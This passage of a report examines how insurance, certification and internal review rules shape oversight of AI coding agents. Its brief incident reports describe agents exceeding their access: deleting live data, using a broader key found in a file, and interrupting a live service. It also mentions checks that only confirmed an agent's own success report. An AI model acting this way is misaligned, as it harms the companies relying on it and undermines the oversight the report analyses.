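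But Trout also cites cases in which insurers underpriced coverage to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI safety risks in a way that reduces them, according to LawAI, a research institute. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, is more optimistic, but mainly about catastrophes that harm outsiders, and only if governments design an insurance requirement carefully. He sees much less potential for insurance to reduce small risks and accidents that hurt a product's own users, because market pressure already gives companies some reason to prevent those. Most known failures of coding agents are of this kind.

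The companies that most need insurance may be the least willing to buy it. If a company with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses it would never have borne itself. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may exclude small firms whose work is worth the risk. Compulsory insurance also improves care only when insurers can observe how much care a company takes.

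### Which AI losses do insurers exclude?

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they may have covered the losses it caused. That began to change in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Another applies to injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which includes systems that can create code.

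These exclusions matter most when software causes physical harm. A heater maker's general liability policy might no longer cover a fire started by an agent-written update. The ticket company would be more likely to need errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims that a company's mistakes cost its clients money. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies. According to Allen, it applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insurer could rely on it even when a claimant only alleges that an agent wrote the faulty code.

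More than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, Allen reports, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers sought permission to exclude AI from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. But an insurer that has permission to use an exclusion may not use it. AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, as aicentral notes in *The coverage gap*. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal (2026) that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

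Insurers have reasons for caution besides the rising number of AI lawsuits. Li says in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents leave thin records and may not behave the same way twice, which makes it hard to set a premium. A flaw in one popular model could also affect thousands of companies at once. An insurance executive quoted in Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error.

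*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares the exclusions to insurers' response to hacking two decades ago, when they removed hacking coverage from ordinary policies and then sold separate cyber insurance. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers now mostly clarify that their policies cover AI-related attacks instead of excluding them.

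That may not help a company whose own agent deletes its data. Cyber policies usually require a security event such as a break-in, and an agent that uses a valid key hasn't broken in. Salangsang calls this "the PocketOS problem". Even policies that explicitly cover AI may limit how much they pay for AI claims. In his example, a company with $5 million of cyber cover has only $500,000 for AI claims, which would pay a quarter of the ticket company's loss.

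An insurance exclusion leaves the loss with the company that runs the agent. This may lead a company with plenty of assets to take more care or use agents less, but one with few assets may carry on as before, and its victims then have no solvent defendant or insurer to pay them.

### Insurance made for agents

A small market for specialist AI insurance has developed. Armilla, which sells through the Lloyd's of London market, covers errors by AI systems and declines in their performance (Lloyd's, *Armilla AI*). Munich Re and AXA XL also offer AI policies, and the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026. Allen says specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would easily cover the ticket company's accident, but not a flaw that affected thousands of a vendor's customers.

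The product closest to coding agents combines insurance with a safety standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, created the standard, AIUC-1, for AI agents. One of the company's founders told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". The first policy backed by the standard covered voice agents from ElevenLabs, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

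In July 2026, Lovable (2026) announced that it had become the first coding agent platform to earn the certificate. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) describes 51 requirements, including secure handling of passwords and keys, isolated environments for running code, and human oversight. Outside testers must attack the system every quarter. Customers who use a certified agent are insured through Lloyd's against the failures the standard aims to prevent.

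This arrangement gives the vendor a reason to add safeguards and gives the insurer a way to check them. The insurer loses money if its standard is too weak, which makes the certificate more credible than a vendor's own promise. But the insurer also earns money by certifying more vendors, so it may be tempted to set an easy standard, especially while serious claims are rare.

Another start-up, Harbor, raised $10 million in October. It wants to continuously monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If this works, Harbor could observe the behaviour it insures, which Shavell considers essential. It could also prevent accidents, and would have a reason to do so because it would cover the losses.

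### Losing customers without losing a lawsuit

A vendor may take care because it fears losing business. In the example, the vendor's liability is capped at $12,000, so the safeguard saves it only $120 a year. If a widely reported accident would also cost the vendor $100,000 in profits from customers who leave, the saving would rise to $1,120 a year and the safeguard would be worth its cost.

Fear of this kind may explain why Replit separated test databases from live ones so soon after a customer complained publicly, without a court ordering it to. Replit also had an obvious fault to fix, so its reputation may not have been the only reason.

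Reputation gives companies a reason to take care only if customers hear about an accident, blame the right company and can switch to another. A tax calculation error whose effects build up slowly may never become public. When a vendor attributes a deletion to "user error", customers may not know whom to believe. People and businesses who aren't customers have even less influence because they have no subscription to cancel, such as a bank that refunds fraudulent charges after a coding tool's mistake exposes card numbers.

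A serious accident could also damage confidence in every company that sells agents. Trout compares this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which hurt the whole nuclear industry. A vendor that spends less on safety keeps all the savings but bears only part of that damage, so fear for the industry's reputation gives it a weak reason to spend more.

Customers also learn little from their own experience when accidents are rare. In the example, the ticket company has a 98% chance of avoiding an accident for a year without the safeguard and a 99% chance with it. It could use the tool for years without noticing the difference. Certification can help because buyers can ask for it before they sign. Lovable's announcement was aimed at corporate purchasing departments, according to Stan, and 80% of the people who build software with Lovable have no technical background. They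 are unlikely to judge the code for themselves, but their employers can refuse to buy a tool that hasn't passed an independent test.

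## What rules inside an organisation lead to real oversight?

If a court orders the ticket company to pay $2 million for its customers' lost orders, the money comes out of the company's general funds. The administrator who issued the broad key, the manager who set the deadline and the director who decided how many engineers to hire pay nothing. Liability can therefore give a company a strong reason to be careful without giving one to the people whose decisions determine how careful it is.

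British regulators can fine senior bank managers personally, but most software companies have to hold their managers accountable themselves. A company could charge the loss from an outage to the budget of the department that ran the agent, or make managers' bonuses depend on outages as well as launches. It could also record who chose each permission, deadline and staffing level. However, a department head whose budget is charged for every outage has a reason to hide the small ones.

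### An approver for each change, or an owner for the service

The usual rule is that somebody approves each change and answers for it. Romanchuk and Bondar describe how this rule breaks down at a company whose agents produce more than people can understand. When something fails, nobody has both authorised the change and understood it. The reviewer says that the automated checks passed, but some of those checks only confirmed that the agent had reported success.

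They think such a company has three options:

- It can hold agents to the number of changes that people can check, and give up much of the speed it bought them for.
- It can make a named person responsible for a batch of changes or a whole system, and accept that some changes will go unread.
- It can let the automated system deploy on its own authority and treat the results as the organisation's liability, so that no individual answers for any particular change.

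Under the second option, the owner of the ticket company's payment service would answer for every wrong charge, whichever agent wrote the code. She would decide which changes people must read, which systems the agents' keys can access and how quickly new versions go out, and she could stop releases. These powers would give her control over most causes of an accident, whereas an engineer who approves changes controls only one.

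The owner still needs to know how good the unread changes are, and she can find out by reading a random sample. Suppose agents make 40 low-risk changes a week, two of them faulty, and she reads ten. The chance that she sees at least one of the faulty ones is

1 − (30/40 × 29/39) ≈ 44%

Over four such weeks it rises to about 90%. Sampling is a poor way to stop a particular fault, but she can soon learn from it whether the agents are making mistakes.

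Romanchuk and Bondar say that every option has drawbacks and don't recommend one over the others. They offer no evidence on how well ownership works in practice. Google's engineers have described a related practice, the error budget. A service with a target of 99.9% availability may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it exceeds that allowance, the team stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again, which gives a team that wants to release quickly a reason to release carefully.

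Ownership fails if the owner lacks the power to control the service. If another department issues the access keys and a director sets the release dates, naming an owner only shifts the blame to someone more senior. Averages are also a poor warning of rare disasters, because a service can meet its target for years and then lose all its data in an afternoon. It makes sense to keep individual approval as well for changes that could cause such a loss.

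### Review graded by risk and reversibility

Meta, which owns Facebook, has published results from a very large system for deciding which changes people need to read. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, explain how an agent's change can merge without human review:

1. Fixed rules exclude whole categories, such as open-source code and code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.
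2. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Normally only the safest 20% of changes can continue, but the limit is 50% for some task templates with a good record.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must find only safe kinds of edit, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
4. The change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

A task template qualifies only if its changes have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely reversed or rejected them. Meta also sets a daily cap on merged changes for each template, ranging from 10 to 2,000.

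The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, some of them written by people, and merged about 331,000. The reviewed changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often, but Meta had picked them for being safe. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause 40% of incidents, so a flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause one as an unflagged change, before any review. Comparing the reviewed changes with other changes therefore can't show that automated review is as good as human review, and Adams and colleagues don't treat the comparison as causal.

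They also report that safety stayed stable when Meta relaxed a limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. That is somewhat better evidence, though other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

Meta's score estimates the chance of harm, but it also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's IMDA, describes how the automation company Dayos sorts its internal IT requests. Dayos considers how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include production deployments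 and security changes.

Graded review depends on sorting changes correctly. A one-line edit to a settings file can look trivial but switch off backups, and a model trained on past incidents may not recognise a new kind. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) raises the further problem of how much independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. It suggests that high-risk changes should also go through separate security checks, human-written tests, and a review by the code's owner.

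### Shorter queues and a second person

If agents open 60 changes a day and the team can properly read 20, the backlog grows by 40 a day and reaches 200 after a working week. Before Meta automated some of its reviews, thousands of changes were waiting in some of its large groups. The ticket company could instead stop its agents from opening new changes whenever 20 are waiting. A new change would then wait about a day:

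waiting time ≈ changes waiting ÷ changes read per day = 20 ÷ 20 = 1 day

This limit makes the shortage of reviewers visible to managers, who must then hire more people, take on less work or openly relax the rule. It fails if engineers skim to clear the queue, or if agents pack more into each change. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 55% had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes to several files. The limit should therefore cover the size of changes as well as their number.

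Companies also commonly forbid programmers to approve their own work, but that rule may not be enough when an agent writes the code. If an engineer assigns a task to an agent and the agent opens the pull request under its own account, the platform may treat the agent as the author and let the engineer approve the code without a second person being involved. GitHub prevents this for its own agent, but a company using other agents needs to check that its rules identify who assigned the task.

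A second person might notice that the instruction "clear out the old orders" is ambiguous, which the manager who wrote it could miss because she knows what she meant. But the second person usually knows less about the task, and two colleagues with the same deadline may approve each other's changes without checking them properly. It would help if whoever assigned the task wrote down what the agent should change and what it should leave alone. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 21% of developers said they relied on another developer to review agents' code.

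### Narrow keys and staged releases

Rules about code changes don't cover commands that an agent runs directly. Wu and colleagues found that developers who review code carefully are often casual about those commands. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not compensate with more safeguards.

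Restricting an agent's access works even when no one is watching it. If an agent's credentials work only on the test database, it can't use them to delete live orders, however it interprets its instructions. IMDA recommends enforcing limits through access controls rather than instructions to the agent, and making permissions expire after a set time or session. It also suggests that an agent should never have more access than the person who authorises it. This is useful only as an upper limit, because an agent often needs much less access than its user. At Amazon, an agent with an engineer's broad permissions interrupted a live service.

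Agents' keys tend to gain permissions over time, because engineers ask for more access when an agent keeps getting blocked and rarely ask to have it removed later. An agent may also find a key with broader access in a file, as one did at PocketOS. Only 53% of the developers in the survey said they restricted their agents' access at all.

Staged release limits the damage from faults that everyone missed. Suppose the ticket site sells to 1,000 buyers an hour and a new version charges each of them twice. If the company gives the new version to everyone and notices after two hours, it has overcharged 2,000 people. If it starts with 5% of buyers, it overcharges 100 in the same time. With fewer complaints, the company might take six hours to notice, but it would still overcharge only 300.

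Companies can introduce the agents themselves in the same way. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It built central logging before extending their use to other agencies.

Staged release works best for faults that show up quickly and are reversible. Rolling back to the old version doesn't restore deleted data or recover stolen card numbers. It can even make things worse, as it did when Knight Capital removed new code from its working servers. A company needs to practise rolling back before it relies on it.

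### How a bonus for speed undoes a duty to review

Suppose the ticket company requires its engineers to read every change they approve and pays them $5 for each approval. An engineer has two hours a day for reviewing. Reading a change properly takes 30 minutes, and skimming takes five.

| | Reads properly | Skims |
|---|---|---|
| Changes approved in a day | 4 | 24 |
| Bonus for the day | $20 | $120 |
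| Bonus for 220 working days | $4,400 | $26,400 |

Skimming earns her an extra $22,000 a year. Suppose it also leads to one accident every five years that the company traces to her, and she loses $20,000 in pay each time. Her expected penalty is $4,000 a year, so she is $18,000 a year better off if she ignores the duty. The penalty would have to exceed $110,000 per accident to outweigh the bonus, and she may be unable to pay that much. The company could remove the temptation by abolishing the bonus.

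Promotions and team targets can have the same effect as paying people for each approval, which few companies do. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others. The survey can't establish that the pressure caused the approvals, but a manager who sets a target for merged changes should expect some pressure and some approvals of code that developers don't fully understand.

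A company can look for rubber-stamping by tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, as IMDA recommends. Few rejections can also mean that the agent works well. To distinguish the two, the company could occasionally add a harmless copy of a change with a known fault to the review queue, much as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If these measures affect pay, though, engineers may reject good changes or leave them open on the screen to make their reviews look longer.

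### What should the records show?

After an accident, investigators need to connect the damage to an agent, an instruction, a set of permissions and an approval.

| Question | Useful record | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The agent's own account, with the versions of the tool and the model | Why the model chose that action |
| On whose instruction? | The full text of the task and the account that sent it | Whether the agent understood it as intended |
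| With what access? | The keys the agent held, and those it used | Whether anyone knew how much each key allowed |
| What did the approver examine? | The files she opened, the tests she ran and a note of what she skipped | Whether she understood what she read |

IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, linking it to a responsible person or department, and recording whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user. It also recommends logs that nobody can delete. However, only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

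A good log can also show that a check never happened. Khan and K S (2026) analysed the records of 45 coding-agent sessions in *Soei*. They estimated that in 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code, no person or tool independently verified the work after the last edit. The sample was small, and the true figure could plausibly lie between 17% and 36%.

Labels attached to the code are more fragile. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a line naming the AI model can become separated from the code it describes when programmers combine or copy changes.

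Two widely used standards cover part of this record. With in-toto, whoever carries out a step in producing software signs a statement about that step, so others can check that the finished software came from the expected steps. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels of increasingly strict requirements for such evidence. Its build records identify the system that built the software, the settings used and the other software it drew on.

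If an intruder replaced the ticket app's payment module after the engineers had approved the source code, these records could expose the switch. But if an agent wrote the double charge into the source code and an engineer approved it unread, every signature would still be valid. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating such records as automatic proof that software is safe, that it meets its requirements or that a person with authority approved it.

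SLSA also has four levels for source code, which *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) summarises. The lowest requires a version control system, and the highest requires independent review by more than one trusted person. Even at the highest level, the evidence shows only that the reviews took place, not that the reviewers understood the change. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), lists of a product's components don't even record which model made a change or whether a person reviewed it.

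### Learning from mistakes without punishing them

The people who know most about an accident are often those who made the mistakes, and they have a reason to keep quiet if they expect punishment. Many software companies therefore hold blame-free reviews after an outage. Colleagues work out what made the mistake possible and how to prevent another, and the company promises not to punish honest errors.

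Aviation offers the best-known precedent. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early because of a misunderstanding and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a crash after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The American regulator then set up a national reporting scheme, which NASA, with no power to punish pilots, has run since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The scheme has collected more than two million reports, but it is only one of many reasons flying has become safer.

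In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that better-led teams had higher recorded rates of medication errors, the opposite of what she expected. She attributed this to their members being more willing to report errors. Evidence from only eight units is limited, but it is a good reason not to reward a software team for having few reported incidents.

A reporting scheme doesn't guarantee reports. In 2012, inspectors at the US health department found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed patients in their sample, often because they didn't think they had to report the event.

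People can still answer for harm under blame-free reviews, provided the promise not to punish has limits. The aviation scheme excludes crimes, accidents and deliberate violations from its protection. A software company could likewise protect an engineer who misread a script and still discipline one who lied about having read it. The protected engineer also has to explain what she did to colleagues who can question her, which is a large part of accountability. The company still owes its customers compensation, whatever it promises its staff.

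The threat of lawsuits can make it harder for companies to learn from incidents. American law shields many hospital safety reports from use in court, but software companies generally have no similar protection for incident reviews. If a review includes the words "we knew this key was too broad", they could become a victim's best evidence, so the company's lawyers may prefer a vague review.

Even a frank review achieves little if it ends with a reminder to be careful. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without checking them closely, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavier users may hear of more problems, but the difference remained after adjusting for how much people used agents. A review is more useful if it leads to an access key with fewer permissions or a separate backup, because neither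 relies on anyone remembering the lesson.

### What public rules require

IMDA's voluntary framework, now in version 1.5, recommends that organisations limit what agents can do, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and prepare users. It calls for human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for refusing an action by default when the human supervisor can't be reached. The framework itself sets no penalty for companies that ignore this advice, though a court might consider the advice when deciding what reasonable care required.

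The European Union has binding rules, but they cover coding agents only in part.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems built into products |

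The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. Manufacturers must already report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*). They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours (TechInformed, *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*). These duties also cover older products, even those the manufacturer no longer supports (Addleshaw Goddard, *CRA reporting obligations*).

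If attackers exploited a flaw that an agent had written into a connected heater's software, the heater's maker would have to report it. If an agent deleted an ordinary ticket website's orders, the website's operator would probably not have to report it, because the Act covers online services only when they support a product that it covers. From December 2027, manufacturers must also test and review their products' security regularly, but the Act doesn't require a person to read each change.

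The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Organisations that use these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is more than many companies now do for code approvals. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law published in July postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates.

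Software development is not on the Act's list of high-risk areas, which includes employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Augment Code's *EU AI Act 2026*, a guide from a company that sells coding tools, concludes that standard coding assistants are probably not covered by the high-risk rules, though AI used to evaluate workers or allocate their tasks can be. So if the ticket company used AI to score how carefully its engineers approve changes, the scoring system might need human oversight under the Act even if the coding agent did not.
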